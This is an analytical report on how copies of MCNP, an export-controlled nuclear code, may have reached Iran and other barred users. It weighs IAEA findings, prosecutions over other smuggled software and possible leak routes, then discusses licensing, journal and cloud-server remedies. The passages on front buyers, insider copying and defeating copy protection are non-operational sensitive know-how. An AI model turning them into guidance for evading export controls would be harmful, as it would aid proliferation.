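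A conference paper from July 2016 is harder to explain as civilian work. Three Iranian researchers used MCNP to calculate how much uranium metal it takes to sustain a chain reaction, at enrichments up to weapons grade. They presented this as a way to make reactors more efficient, but reactor designers have little use for a ball of weapons-grade metal.

There are still innocent explanations. A sphere is the simplest shape to model, so this could be a student exercise, and people who store highly enriched uranium need such figures to avoid accidents. The authors also presented the work openly in Saint Petersburg. Calculating when a chain reaction can sustain itself is different from simulating an explosion, so the paper probably didn't break Section T even on the worst reading. Unlike the breast cancer paper, though, it deserves a follow-up question.

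Some of the details in the study are wrong. It calls SRIM a variant of MCNP, but SRIM is a separate program that calculates how ions slow down and stop in a material, and it doesn't track neutrons. A passage quoted from a paper about MCNPX carries a footnote to a different paper, on fusion targets. One 2017 article is described as if it were two studies. These errors wouldn't invalidate the argument, but the study neither lists all 157 papers nor counts how many used MCNP, so readers can't check whether similar mistakes affect the finding that MCNP was the most common code.

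### People are better evidence than software

Marshall (2015) read Iranian research this way in *Dispersed but Not Degraded*, going through scientific papers and company websites for the Critical Threats Project of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The papers were mostly about explosives and materials. He concluded that, in the worst case, Iran might already be technically able to complete every part of a weapon.

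Marshall had no comparison country either, but he paid more attention to who had written the papers. He connected several of the authors to SPND or to Malek Ashtar University, which has close links to the defence ministry. Such connections are more informative than the use of MCNP, because thousands of people run the code and very few of them have worked for a military research organisation.

The closest link between MCNP and the suspected weapons programme is Majid Shahriari, who was assassinated in 2010. Gorwitz and colleagues name him as one of the physicists in Iran's weaponization work and connect him with the development of codes. He is almost certainly the M. Shahriari whose name is on the Iranian MCNP papers from 1999, 2002 and 2004. If the study is right, at least one early Iranian user of MCNP was also involved in weapons research, though this doesn't show that he used MCNP for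 it.

His co-author on the 2002 paper, Ali Akbar Salehi, later ran Iran's civil nuclear agency. In July 2015 Salehi signed the agreement under which the IAEA would complete its investigation of Iran's past work.

### What the IAEA found about modelling

In addition to published papers, the IAEA had information from member states. In 2011 it reported that two of them had told it about modelling done in 2008 and 2009 and had given it some of the models and results. The IAEA wrote that the application of these studies "to anything other than a nuclear explosive is unclear". A member state also told it that in 1997 Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-armed country for courses on shock waves in metals and on Monte Carlo computer codes for neutron calculations.

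The agency also read the scientific literature and found papers on neutron transport from groups at Shahid Beheshti University and Amirkabir University, and papers on explosives by other Iranians. It noted that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research, and also have applications in nuclear explosives. It was more cautious than Gorwitz and colleagues would be in 2024, and didn't treat the papers by themselves as proof of anything.

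The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, and noted "the incomplete and fragmented nature of those calculations". The text reproduced in the United States Institute of Peace's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* adds that the agency had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009.

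An ordinary-looking paper could become evidence if its details match those in other documents. In its assessment, the agency compared published Iranian papers on neutron calculations with studies that member states had given it, and found some matching text, dimensions and other parameters. Such a match is stronger evidence than another paper about shielding because it is much less likely to be a coincidence. The same people may have done both kinds of work, though a forger could also have borrowed from the published papers. The agency believed that the modelling had taken place.

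The IAEA does not name MCNP in either of its two discussions of modelling. The 1997 training request mentions Monte Carlo codes in general, and there are many such codes, so these findings don't show that an unauthorized copy of MCNP contributed to weapons work.

Gorwitz and colleagues studied research published from 2016 onwards, after the agency had finished its assessment, so their work is consistent with the absence of credible indications up to 2015. The agency did find modelling from 2005–2009, but this doesn't confirm that the modelling later resumed. An IAEA spokesperson restated the 2015 findings in May 2018 (IAEA, 2018).

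### Iran's replies, and the argument over the findings

Iran denies that it ever modelled a nuclear explosive. In 2008 it told the agency that nothing supported the claim about the training courses. In October 2014 it told the agency that the neutron papers were based on the work of one person who had written a doctoral thesis, and it showed the agency the thesis in April 2015. That would explain why the papers exist, but it would not explain why they resemble the member states' documents unless somebody had used the papers to make those documents.

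Iran said the explosives modelling had conventional military uses and was therefore not the IAEA's concern. At later meetings it declined to discuss the details for the same reason. The IAEA accepted that some of the modelling applies to conventional explosives.

Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of fabricating evidence, according to the Associated Press (2012). The news agency had obtained a diagram of a simulated nuclear explosion from officials of a country that opposed Iran's programme. A diplomat it described as neutral confirmed that the diagram was one of those the IAEA had cited. Albright thought it looked genuine but was meant more "to understand the process" than to design a weapon. Iran's delegate said he hadn't heard of the project. Two weeks later, Common Dreams (2012) published a claim that the diagram appeared to be adapted from one on the internet. The head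 of the IAEA would neither confirm nor deny that it was part of the agency's evidence.

Both sides found support in the 2015 assessment. *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, opened by saying that the IAEA had no credible indications of suspicious work, but left the words "after 2009" out of that sentence. *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, from the Wisconsin Project in the United States, stressed how much was still unexplained. *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, notes that the agency had to report by December 2015 and that its director general admitted beforehand that gaps remained.

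The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* objected to a *New York Times* description of Iran as "actively designing a nuclear weapon until 2009". It argued that a weapons designer would need fragmented modelling, but that such modelling is not enough for a design. This seems the fairest reading of "fragmented". The same argument applies to MCNP, which can be used to answer only some of a weapons designer's questions.

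### What the survey adds about the copies

The 2024 study is more useful as a list of who in Iran has been running which codes. The recent papers in the small sample named nothing newer than MCNPX. But Gorwitz and colleagues cite a 2024 article on designing a shielded room to produce molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals use for scans, and report that it used MCNP6 for its calculations. If they identified the version correctly, the newer code has reached researchers working on Iranian facilities. The study doesn't give addresses for all of the article's authors, so somebody would need to check the article before counting this as an unauthorized copy.

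A 2019 conference paper from Tehran has MCNPX 2.7.0 in its title, so that version had arrived at least three years before the grid therapy papers were published.

Another paper, from 2020, reportedly used a "modified" MCNPX. This might mean that its authors had the source code. But people also call a program modified when they have only connected it to another one, as a researcher at the Islamic Azad University did in 2021 to extract reaction data automatically. The 2020 paper is therefore worth following up, but it doesn't yet prove that anyone in Iran has the source code.

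The study contains nothing about how any of these copies reached Iran. It does discuss smuggling elsewhere, referring to documented cases in which Iran illegally acquired high-speed cameras. For MCNP, it mentions that the code is under "rigorous export control" and then describes what Iranians calculated with it.

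## How could copies have reached barred users?

No public evidence traces a particular copy of MCNP from a lawful holder to a user in a barred country. But MCNP used to have a second distributor, licensed users sometimes run it for other people, and US prosecutors have described how other controlled software reached Iran and a Chinese military university.

The table ranks six possible routes by the evidence for them. "Documented" means there is evidence of the practice with MCNP itself. "Plausible" means it has happened with similar software or fits the known facts. "Merely asserted" means people have only suggested it.

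| Route | Best evidence | What is missing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution from Paris | Los Alamos named the Paris agency as its international distributor | Any delivery to a barred country | Channel documented, leak to a barred country plausible |
| A licensed colleague abroad runs the code | A paper's thanks to someone who did so | The country of the paper's authors | Practice documented, use by a barred country plausible |
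| A licensee keeps or passes on a copy | A conviction over other software taken to Iran | Any case involving MCNP | Plausible |
| A front buyer | A company's admissions about other software | Any case involving MCNP | Plausible |
| Break-in and resale | One guilty plea and an untested indictment over other software | Any case involving MCNP | Plausible |
| Copying among students and laboratories | Guesses on internet forums | Any first-hand account | Merely asserted |

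The table doesn't rank the routes by likelihood. Informal copying would be at the bottom even if it were the most common route, because two students who copy a folder leave nothing for a prosecutor to find.

### Distribution from Paris

When Los Alamos released MCNP4B in 1997, RSICC distributed it only within the United States. Users elsewhere got it from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) in Paris, part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. H. G. Hughes described this arrangement in a 1997 abstract reproduced on the research search portal WorldWideScience. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP5* (2006) still named the NEA as the international distributor and said its package was the same as RSICC's. The laboratory also told users they needed C and Fortran compilers, which turn source code into an executable, so the package probably included the source code.

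The NEA's library for collecting and distributing nuclear programs opened in Ispra, Italy, in 1964. The United States became an observer to the library's successor, the NEA Data Bank, in 1977, and the two exchanged software packages under bilateral agreements, according to Fleming (2025) in *NEA perspectives*.

The accession dates in NEA (2017) help show which countries could order from it. Going by those dates, the agency had 27 members in 1997, mostly in Western Europe but also including Turkey, Japan, South Korea and Mexico. None of the five barred countries was a member then or by 2017. Only some members took part in the Data Bank.

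According to an NEA site licence, the Data Bank also supplied programs, under an arrangement with the IAEA, to IAEA member states outside both the NEA and the OECD. Iran, Cuba, Sudan and Syria are IAEA members, but North Korea left in 1994.

An Iranian institute still seems unlikely to have obtained MCNP4B by ordering it from the NEA Data Bank in Paris. The United States banned almost all exports to Iran in 1995, two years before that version came out, and the NEA needed American cooperation to get the code. Earlier versions are harder to rule out, because it isn't clear whether the arrangement with the IAEA covered American programs in those years. The Data Bank's shipping records for Iran would show whether it sent any version there.

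A leak from a lawful customer in a member country is more likely. The NEA introduced single-user licences on 1 November 2020 (NEA, 2020) and had used site licences before that. If MCNP was distributed under similar site licences in the 1990s, a whole institute could have shared one delivery. A visiting researcher might then have found the program on a shared computer, with nobody in particular responsible for it.

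The NEA Data Bank in Paris stopped distributing MCNP at some point between 2006 and 2014. By October 2014 the NEA was asking people who attended its MCNP courses to prove they had a licence. NEA's *Proof of MCNP license* told them to log in to RSICC's website and forward the list of programs they could use, so RSICC was probably licensing foreign users directly by then. The Data Bank doesn't distribute any version today, according to NEA's *MCNP (RSICC-ONLY CCC-850)*, but it still provides nuclear data in the format MCNP reads.

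The service for IAEA member states has since stopped and restarted. NEA announced that the service had resumed after a six-year pause, with an IAEA liaison officer stationed at the Data Bank since December 2019. By September 2021 it was handling more than 25 requests a month, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Zoonotic Diseases* (2021), and its users included Brazil's national laboratory for radiation measurement. NEA suspended the service again on 1 December 2022 but now lists it as ongoing.

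None of this made MCNP available again. The IAEA excludes every program from RSICC and advises its member states to contact RSICC directly, which does not help an Iranian institute. Even for other programs, the rules in NEA's *Data Bank Services to IAEA Countries* are now much like RSICC's. Users must send requests through a liaison officer at their institute, whose appointment the country's atomic energy commission must approve. They may not share the program and must destroy it when they leave the institute.

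These dates limit what the Paris channel can explain. It readily explains the use of MCNP4B and MCNP4C in the early Iranian papers. It could also explain MCNPX 2.7.0, from about 2011, but only if the NEA was still distributing the Los Alamos codes then. MCNP6 had its first production release in 2013, about a year before the NEA was checking RSICC's records. If Gorwitz and colleagues are right that a 2024 article on an Iranian facility used MCNP6, that copy probably came by another route.

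### A licensed colleague abroad runs the code

A researcher without MCNP can ask a licensed user in another country to run the calculation and send back the results. The evidence for this comes from an internet forum thread, *What circumstances allow for use of trade secret software*, in which a user, apparently the same random_soldier, asked again how Tehran researchers had obtained MCNP. One reply quoted the acknowledgements of the paper *Assessment of different MCNP Monte Carlo codes in electron absorbed dose*, which thank Jon Cox, "who ran the MCNP-5 simulations in Los Alamos National Laboratory".

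If the quotation is accurate, someone ran the code for another group's paper at the laboratory that develops it, so researchers do each other this favour. But the quotation doesn't give the group's country, so it isn't evidence that anyone has done the same for a barred user. The question was also about a different paper, which dealt with neutron moderators.

Another theory in the thread involves the IAEA, which the questioner said had supported the Tehran project. A reply pointed out that the IAEA seems to be a generally authorized destination. This is true, but it doesn't allow the agency to give MCNP to a university in Tehran. An IAEA employee could have run the calculation for the Tehran group, just as another colleague could have.

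RSICC has a similar, lawful arrangement. Valentine presents RSICC's secure cloud server as a way to address concerns about access for users from outside Appendix A. Someone who can only log in to a server can take home results but shouldn't be able to take the program.

If barred users mostly relied on colleagues with access to run MCNP for them, their countries would have MCNP results but few copies, and the controls would have worked better than the papers suggest. This probably isn't the case, because a colleague is unlikely to run a two-month calculation as a favour, or to keep running calculations for a group that publishes MCNP results year after year.

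### A licensee keeps or passes on a copy

If the graduate in São Paulo who forgot to wipe her laptop later took a job in a barred country, her unauthorized copy could go with her.

It would take very few such people to supply a country. According to Valentine's figures, more than 6,000 copies have gone to foreign organisations since 2010. If each of 6,000 copies independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a barred user, the expected number of leaks would be three, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^−3, or about 95%. With a chance of only 1 in 10,000 per copy, it would still be 45%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because these rates are invented and one person may account for several copies, but it shows that the program can get out even if nearly every licensee follows the rules.

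RSICC's 2016 form blocks the most obvious version of this route, in which an Iranian student takes the code home after a doctorate abroad. It doesn't affect copies obtained earlier. Gorwitz's bibliography includes foreign doctoral theses, and some of the people who wrote them may have used MCNP and kept it.

An employee of an American nuclear power station took controlled software to Iran. Mohammad Reza Alavi, a naturalized US citizen born in Tehran, had worked since 1989 as a software engineer at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The plant trained its reactor operators on a simulator that ran on the program 3KeyMaster. The plant's version contained details of the control rooms, along with maps and drawings of the plant, and was worth between $200,000 and $400,000.

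Alavi carried the program to Iran himself, although the case is often described as a download from there. According to *Former Palo Verde Software Engineer Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2008), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, he put it on his own laptop in July 2006, after giving notice that he would resign. He activated it with a registration key from the website of its maker, Western Services Corporation. In August he took the laptop to Iran, where he planned to live and hoped to use the program in a future nuclear job. In October he downloaded a second registration key there, using the name of another Palo Verde employee.

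Alavi needed a second key because each one worked on only one computer. The website generated a key from the serial number of the computer's hard drive, according to the FBI affidavit summarised in Burns (2007), *Internet Download From Iran Leads to Criminal Prosecution in U.S*. Alavi's user name and password still worked about three months after he had resigned. The login came from an internet address in Tehran, and Western Services issued the key anyway. Burns argues that a simple check of the address would have stopped it. One of his readers replied that a smarter user would have hidden his location. That is a fair objection, but cancelling Alavi's account when he left would also have been simple.

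Agents arrested Alavi in April 2007 when he returned to the United States. A jury convicted him in May 2008 of unauthorized access to a protected computer, and a month later he pleaded guilty to transporting stolen goods. Neither is an export offence, although he was originally charged with breaking the sanctions on Iran. He got 15 months in prison.

Alavi was an insider. Palo Verde had good reason to give him access, and no export check would have helped, because he already had the program at work. His login also left a trail that a user of MCNP might not leave. Los Alamos's requirements for MCNP5 list compilers, disk space and memory but no registration key, so a licensee who took it abroad would have had no reason to contact the supplier again.

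### A front buyer

Someone who can't pass the supplier's checks may be able to buy through an organisation that can. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes tools for designing computer chips, has admitted selling to a Chinese military university this way.

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, used American components to build supercomputers that the US government believed were supporting simulations of nuclear explosions. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send it controlled goods. Cadence's export control officer told colleagues about the listing the same day. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was the university under another name.

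The disguise was easy to see through. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence's database gave the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, while the university had a building at 54 Deya Road in the same city. The subsidiary's staff installed hardware on the campus, and people from the university downloaded software from Cadence's website. *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that in May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Some staff earned commission on these sales, and some of them hid the real customer from the company's compliance department.

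Cadence stopped selling to the customer in September 2020, but then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close links to the university. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) counts 56 illegal exports to the university, worth about $45.3 million, and two further violations involving Phytium. The plea agreement also gives 56 exports, but the prosecutors' press release gives at least 59, with no explanation for the difference.

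In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and accept three years' probation. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalties $95 million, but each agency credited part of what the company paid the other, so the total was a little over $140 million. The plea needed a judge's approval, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), updated that September, still describes it only as an agreement to plead guilty.

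The Commerce Department did not add Central South CAD Center to the Entity List until June 2022, nearly two years after Cadence had dropped it as a customer. A clerk who checked the name against the list in 2016 would have found no match. Only people who visited the campus could tell who the customer really was, and some of them had a financial reason to keep quiet.

A front that isn't on a list of denied parties could get past RSICC's check too. The rest of RSICC's procedure would make this harder than it was at Cadence, and a fee of about $1,000 gives the centre little reason to overlook a suspicious order. But Cadence's staff saw the hardware go into the building, while RSICC has only the applicant's own description. A real researcher at a respectable university in a listed country could pass every check and then hand the program to someone else.

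### Break-in and resale

A thief could have obtained MCNP without a licence or an employee's help. In July 2017 the US government unsealed an indictment of two Iranians, Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah, over the theft of PRODAS, a program for designing projectiles, from bullets to guided artillery shells. Exporting it from the United States requires a State Department licence.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company* alleges that Ajily chose valuable programs, and that Rezakhah and others broke into companies' networks to steal them or removed their copy protection. Ajily then allegedly sold the software to Iranian universities, military bodies and government agencies, while noting that the sales broke American export controls. The indictment dates this activity from about 2007 and the break-in at Arrow Tech,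 the Vermont company that makes PRODAS, to October 2012. The news report *Iranian duo charged with hacking US missile simulation software biz* says the pair were inside Arrow Tech's systems for more than five years, but that figure may describe the longer conspiracy rather than the break-in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Iranians Charged with Hacking US Defense Technology Maker* reports that Arrow Tech's customers paid between $40,000 and $800,000, downloaded a locked version of the program from the company's website, and unlocked it with a code from a special hardware key. The indictment alleges that Ajily had Rezakhah break this protection so that he could sell the program freely.

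Nobody has tested these claims against Ajily and Rezakhah in court. The government obtained arrest warrants but announced no arrests. A third man, Nima Golestaneh, admitted providing servers in Canada and the Netherlands for the intrusions. He was in custody from 2013, and the United States returned him to Iran in a prisoner swap in 2016, according to VOA. His guilty plea is strong evidence of the break-in, but the list of Ajily's customers depends on the indictment.

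That list is more relevant to MCNP than the break-in is. If Iranian universities could buy stolen American engineering software from a local dealer, a department might have got its transport code the same way, without dealing with a foreign licensee. The PRODAS case also lends a little support to the forum guess that Iran paid someone with access, though the government's announcement doesn't mention MCNP.

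MCNP is probably also easier to steal than PRODAS was. Arrow Tech had one main network to defend, whereas RSICC has sent MCNP to thousands of people, many of them at universities. A thief would need to break into only one of their computers, and better security at Oak Ridge or Los Alamos would not prevent that.

### Copying among students and laboratories

The simplest explanation is that someone who had MCNP gave it to a friend. In the second forum thread, one poster attributed the copies to smuggling and suggested that a student, a visiting academic or even the cleaner could have done it, but added "Who knows". There is little evidence beyond this guess, and nobody in the thread claimed to have seen it happen.

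Copying MCNP would be easy. A complete installation of MCNP5, including its data libraries, took up 2.3 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The programs 3KeyMaster and PRODAS at least required a key, so a copied file alone wasn't enough to run them. A key would be less useful for a program that comes with its source code, because a competent programmer could remove the check.

Informal copying also best explains how MCNP could spread within a barred country once it had arrived. A few leaks could supply a hundred research groups. One professor can bring back a copy and pass it to his students, who take it with them when they get jobs at other universities. Ten years later, a new student may find it on the department's computer and assume it belongs there. The first copy could have come by any of the other routes.

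The version numbers might help show whether this happened. Lotfalian and colleagues used MCNPX 2.7E, which was probably an interim build. Fewer people normally receive an interim build than a finished release, so if several unconnected Iranian groups used 2.7E, they probably got it from the same source. Los Alamos or RSICC may still have a list of who received it.

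## What can be done once a copy is out?

RSICC cannot delete a copy of MCNP from someone else's computer. It can help investigators find and punish the person who leaked it, and Los Alamos can refuse to train people who have no licence. Journals can retract papers that depend on unlicensed software. RSICC also runs a server where some people can use the program without receiving a copy, which prevents new leaks but doesn't affect copies that are already out.

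### RSICC's records

RSICC keeps a list of the packages it has licensed to each customer, and says customers can ask for a copy of their own list. Each licence request links a named person to an employer, a version of the program and a stated use. RSICC wants applicants to describe that use in the first person, because regulators need to know what the applicant will do with the code, not what the employer needs it for. Applicants also accept the licence and the export control agreement with a personal PIN, so someone who later gave the program to a friend in Tehran would find it hard to claim ignorance of the rules.

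Investigators have used these records. Valentine mentions "several" federal investigations of RSICC's customers, including some by the Department of Energy's Inspector General, the FBI and the US Attorney General's Office. He doesn't explain what the customers had allegedly done, whether MCNP was involved or how the investigations ended. The investigations may have been about smuggling, or about whether, for example, a consultant had a licence for the software he used on a government contract.

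RSICC's records are most useful to an investigator who already has a suspect, because RSICC can look up which versions that person received, when, and for what purpose. If the investigator starts with a copy found on a computer in Isfahan, the records only narrow the source down to everyone who received that version. Tracing the copy to one licensee would require a hidden mark unique to each copy. RSICC's public instructions don't mention such a mark, though RSICC would have good reason to keep one secret. Anyone with the source code could probably remove the mark or build a copy without it.

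The written licence terms for older copies are also weaker. RSICC's agreements have stated only since 1 February 2015 that a licence ends when the user changes employer or purpose. Valentine says the same limits were implicit in earlier licences, but an implicit limit would probably be harder to enforce in court. MCNPX 2.6.0 and 2.7.0, the versions in the recent Iranian papers, came out before the change.

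### What "without issue" can mean

In his June 2023 slides, Valentine says RSICC has distributed over 150,000 packages "without issue." He also mentions the investigations in those slides, so he can't mean that no customer ever came under suspicion. The claim directly follows his description of how RSICC processes requests, so it is probably about shipments, not later copying.

RSICC's check on old copies relies on the customer's honesty. When the graduate in São Paulo leaves her university, she is supposed to tell RSICC that she no longer needs the program, break the disc, send photos of the pieces showing the package name, and declare that she has removed the software from her computers. If she does all this but keeps a copy on a memory stick, RSICC's file on her will look the same as an honest user's. She may already have such a copy, because the licence allows backups.

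RSICC enforces this rule mainly by refusing to send another package to a customer who has changed employers until it has proof that the old one is gone. That doesn't affect customers who never order again. The photos also prove less than they used to. RSICC now delivers packages by download unless the customer explains why a disc or memory stick is necessary, so there may be no disc or stick to break. Its announcement for MCNP6.3.1 still describes a USB stick, and its disposal instructions still mention DVDs.

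Valentine's claim could therefore be true even if hundreds of customers had passed on their copies.

### No known prosecution over MCNP

A brief web search found no prosecution, fine or other penalty over MCNP itself. Such a search would miss sealed cases and any warnings the Department of Energy did not make public.

American prosecutors have prosecuted people over other controlled software. Alavi went to prison for taking the Palo Verde simulator to Iran. Another American received a 20-month sentence for exporting Army aeronautics software to a Chinese university, according to *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

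The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody leaked MCNP. Suppose licensees had passed on 28 copies, about one in a thousand of the more than 28,000 that RSICC has distributed since 2010. If each leak had a 2% chance of leading to a public case, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.98^28, or about 57%. With a 20% chance per leak, it would be about 0.2%. The lack of cases would therefore be reassuring only if investigators caught a large share of leaks, and there is no sign that they do.

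MCNP leaks are also hard to prosecute. The Iranian papers name users but not suppliers, and an American court can't do much to users who stay in Iran. The person who broke the agreement might be a former student in a third country who copied a folder fifteen years ago. Prosecutors would need an informant, a seized computer or an incriminating email to identify that person, and would then have to get them arrested. The threat of prosecution probably deters some licensees, particularly those who live in the United States, but nobody can measure how many.

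### Clusters and classes

Universities often install MCNP on a shared computer cluster, where a careless administrator could let hundreds of people use it. RSICC requires the cluster's operators to check each user's licence. The user gives them an electronic copy of the agreement, and they confirm that the version is right and that the user still works for the employer named in the agreement. If the user has changed employers, the operators must deny access until RSICC approves a new request.

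These rules should reduce the number of people who use MCNP without knowing that they need a licence. The University of Florida's *MCNP Policies and Procedures* has a dedicated policy for HiPerGator, the university's cluster, which is shared by people with many kinds of open and sensitive data. The lists of users that operators send to RSICC each year would also let it notice someone whose licence is for a different version. But RSICC has published no count of the violations it has found this way, and a department running an unauthorized copy has no reason to send RSICC a list.

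Los Alamos National Laboratory checks people again before admitting them to its MCNP classes. Its *MCNP® Online Class Registration* (2021) form collects all of an applicant's citizenships, their employer, the version they use and the date they got their licence from RSICC. Laboratory staff screen applicants against lists of denied parties and verify the licence, and the form has a space to record the government's export decision.

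The proof is a copy of the licence. A 2018 sample, RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code*, tells users not to black out anything before sending it to the laboratory's MCNP Registrar. An unlicensed user would probably not pass this check, and would have to learn from colleagues, manuals and trial and error instead. The program would keep working, though, and someone who has used it for ten years may not need a class.

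The sample licence gives RSICC no right to inspect the user's computer and sets no penalty for breaking the terms. If RSICC suspects that a licensee has shared a copy, it can refuse the licensee's next request or tell the authorities. A refusal matters less to a researcher who is satisfied with the old version than to one who wants new releases.

### Could journals refuse the papers?

Journals can notice unlicensed use more easily than RSICC can, because authors send them manuscripts that name the software. In 2024 Elsevier's *Ain Shams Engineering Journal* retracted two papers about dam failures because the authors had used FLOW-3D, which simulates the flow of liquids and gases, without a license. Both groups of authors were in Egypt.

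The journal acted because the software's maker complained. According to Retraction Watch's *Complaint from engineering software company prompts two retractions*, Flow Science, a company in Santa Fe, offered to sell the authors licences and warned them that it would otherwise ask for a retraction, but they did not reply. The authors admitted having no licence, according to the editor's note, which Slashdot's *Academic Papers Yanked After Authors Found To Have Used Unlicensed Software* quotes from a news report in *The Register*. The note also cites a condition of submission that authors use software only with the owner's permission.

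One of the two notices is Aman, Rezk and Nasr (2024), *Retraction Notice to "Effect of tailwater depth on non-cohesive earth dam failure"*. The original paper came out in 2023, so it stood for about a year. Neither the complaint nor the editor's note suggests that the results were wrong.

The same approach could work for MCNP in principle. The company that runs Los Alamos owns the copyright and could complain as Flow Science did, and RSICC could check its records to see whether any of a paper's authors had a licence. A brief search found no retraction of this kind. *Retraction notice to "A new strategy to select axial power distribution"* is the nearest example from a nuclear journal. It withdrew a 2016 article by Korean researchers from the *Annals of Nuclear Energy*. The researchers asked for the retraction themselves, over confidential data rather than software.

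The *Ain Shams* rule also depends on the authors' word. A journal could ask them to attach the licence that Los Alamos requires before its classes, which would take a licensed author a few minutes. The recent Iranian papers show no sign that the journals asked for proof. Since 2004 the US Treasury has generally allowed publishers to do ordinary work, such as editing, on papers by academics in Iran. A journal therefore can't simply cite the sanctions as a reason to reject a paper, although the permission doesn't make an unauthorized copy of MCNP lawful.

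Retractions would hurt researchers whose careers depend on publishing. Flow Science wanted the Egyptian authors as customers, so it could offer them a licence as a way to avoid retraction. But RSICC can't sell a licence to an Iranian, so a complaint about an Iranian paper could only lead to a retraction or have no effect.

Commercial owners also have more reason to look for unlicensed users, because they can charge the ones they find. Retraction Watch describes a questionnaire that tests whether patients take their medicines, which can cost up to $100,000 to license. In one year, its representative contacted hundreds of people about using it without permission, and some of them had to pay afterwards. Los Alamos staff earn nothing by checking papers on subjects such as hospital walls for unlicensed use of MCNP.

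There is also a good argument against strict checks by journals. Authors who expected a retraction would probably write "a Monte Carlo code" instead of "MCNPX 2.7.0", or send the paper to a journal that didn't check. The copies would still be in use, but outsiders would lose most of the public evidence about which versions have reached Iran and who has them. Gorwitz and colleagues could not have done their survey if authors had left out the names of the programs they used. A government worried about weapons work would probably gain more from this information than from the retraction of a paper about concrete.

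### Running the code without receiving it

RSICC can avoid some of these problems by letting people use the program remotely instead of giving them copies. In 2014 Valentine's team set up a secure cloud server at Oak Ridge for people the rules would otherwise have barred from using MCNP. *International Secure Platform for Export-Controlled Computing Tools*, a presentation on the project, describes the server as an alternative to distributing codes that carry a greater risk of diversion to the wrong people or uses.

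An MCNP user normally describes a problem in a text file that lists the shapes, materials, radiation source and quantities to calculate. The user uploads that file to the cloud server, which runs the program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) and returns the results. ORNL's *Computing Resources* explains that users submit their analyses without access to the executable or the source code.

FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals to use certain U.S. nuclear*, a news report from the server's early years, describes the precautions. The server has no connection to the laboratory's ordinary computers. It accepts only plain text files and blocks anyone who tries to upload another type. It holds no source code, and Valentine told FedScoop that his team had taken steps to keep stolen executables from running on any other computer. He didn't explain how, so it is hard to judge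 how well this would stop hackers like those who allegedly broke the protection on PRODAS.

RSICC also keeps a copy of every user's input and output files, and tells users so. Once RSICC has sent out a copy of the code, it knows only what the applicant promised to do with it, but on the server it can look at each calculation. It can also close an account, which is the nearest thing to recalling a copy.

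Valentine's *Knowledge Management*, a paper from about 2016, puts the number of people using the server at just over 80, or about one in 200 of RSICC's more than 16,000 active customers at the time. Most were foreign nationals at American universities. Others were working on ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, for which MCNP was the chosen design tool. Two Russians were using the server in a project with the Department of Energy to estimate radiation doses to people living around Chernobyl.

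Before the server, the ITER group sent their jobs to someone at Oak Ridge, who ran the code for them. If the input had an error, they had to wait to find out and then send it again. With the server, they could see the error message themselves, correct the file and rerun it.

Cloud access to MCNP costs more than a copy. Under the fees that took effect in November 2025, RSICC charges $1,750 for people who may use only the cloud server, $1,182 for a copy that needs extensive export control reviews, and $940 for one that doesn't. People approved only for the server may not run MCNP on another cluster, even one at their own university.

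Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought RSICC was being too generous. He told FedScoop that MCNP is "not a complete nuclear weapon design tool" but can do calculations that would support weapon design, and he wanted a better reason for opening it up than letting graduate students try out reactor designs. Valentine replied that people were unlikely to do anything illicit on a system where others could easily review all their files.

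Valentine's reply is convincing for obvious misuse but weaker for ambiguous cases, because a reviewer at Oak Ridge would find a calculation's purpose as hard to judge as the analysts who read the Iranian papers did. The reviewer would at least have the complete input and know who submitted it. Lyman also compares the server with no access, but a Chinese student in Michigan might otherwise borrow a classmate's copy, and the server could well prevent that leak.

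Moving everyone to the server would be harder. FedScoop reports that it can handle 100 to 200 simultaneous users, far fewer than RSICC has customers, and some calculations take months. Users who can upload only text also can't change the source code, and probably can't connect MCNP to their own programs. Companies with confidential reactor designs might not want a government laboratory to keep their input files. A company that offers an AI model over the internet while keeping the weights to itself faces similar problems with capacity and privacy.

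The server doesn't affect Iran's existing copies, and Iranian researchers probably can't switch to it, since RSICC's 2016 form bars them. Even if RSICC stopped distributing the code, every copy of MCNPX 2.7.0 outside its control would still run.

SCALE, a package of nuclear codes from Oak Ridge, shows that tightening the rules late doesn't change who already has copies. RSICC dates the Department of Energy's decision to bring SCALE under Part 810 to February 2023, although Valentine was still expecting a formal letter about it in December 2024. The decision covers old versions as well as new ones, so it also changed the rules for copies already distributed. RSICC distributed over 12,000 copies of SCALE between 2010 and December 2024. It now restricts new copies to Americans and citizens of Appendix A countries, with a few exceptions that include access through the cloud server.

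## What did the controls still keep from barred users?

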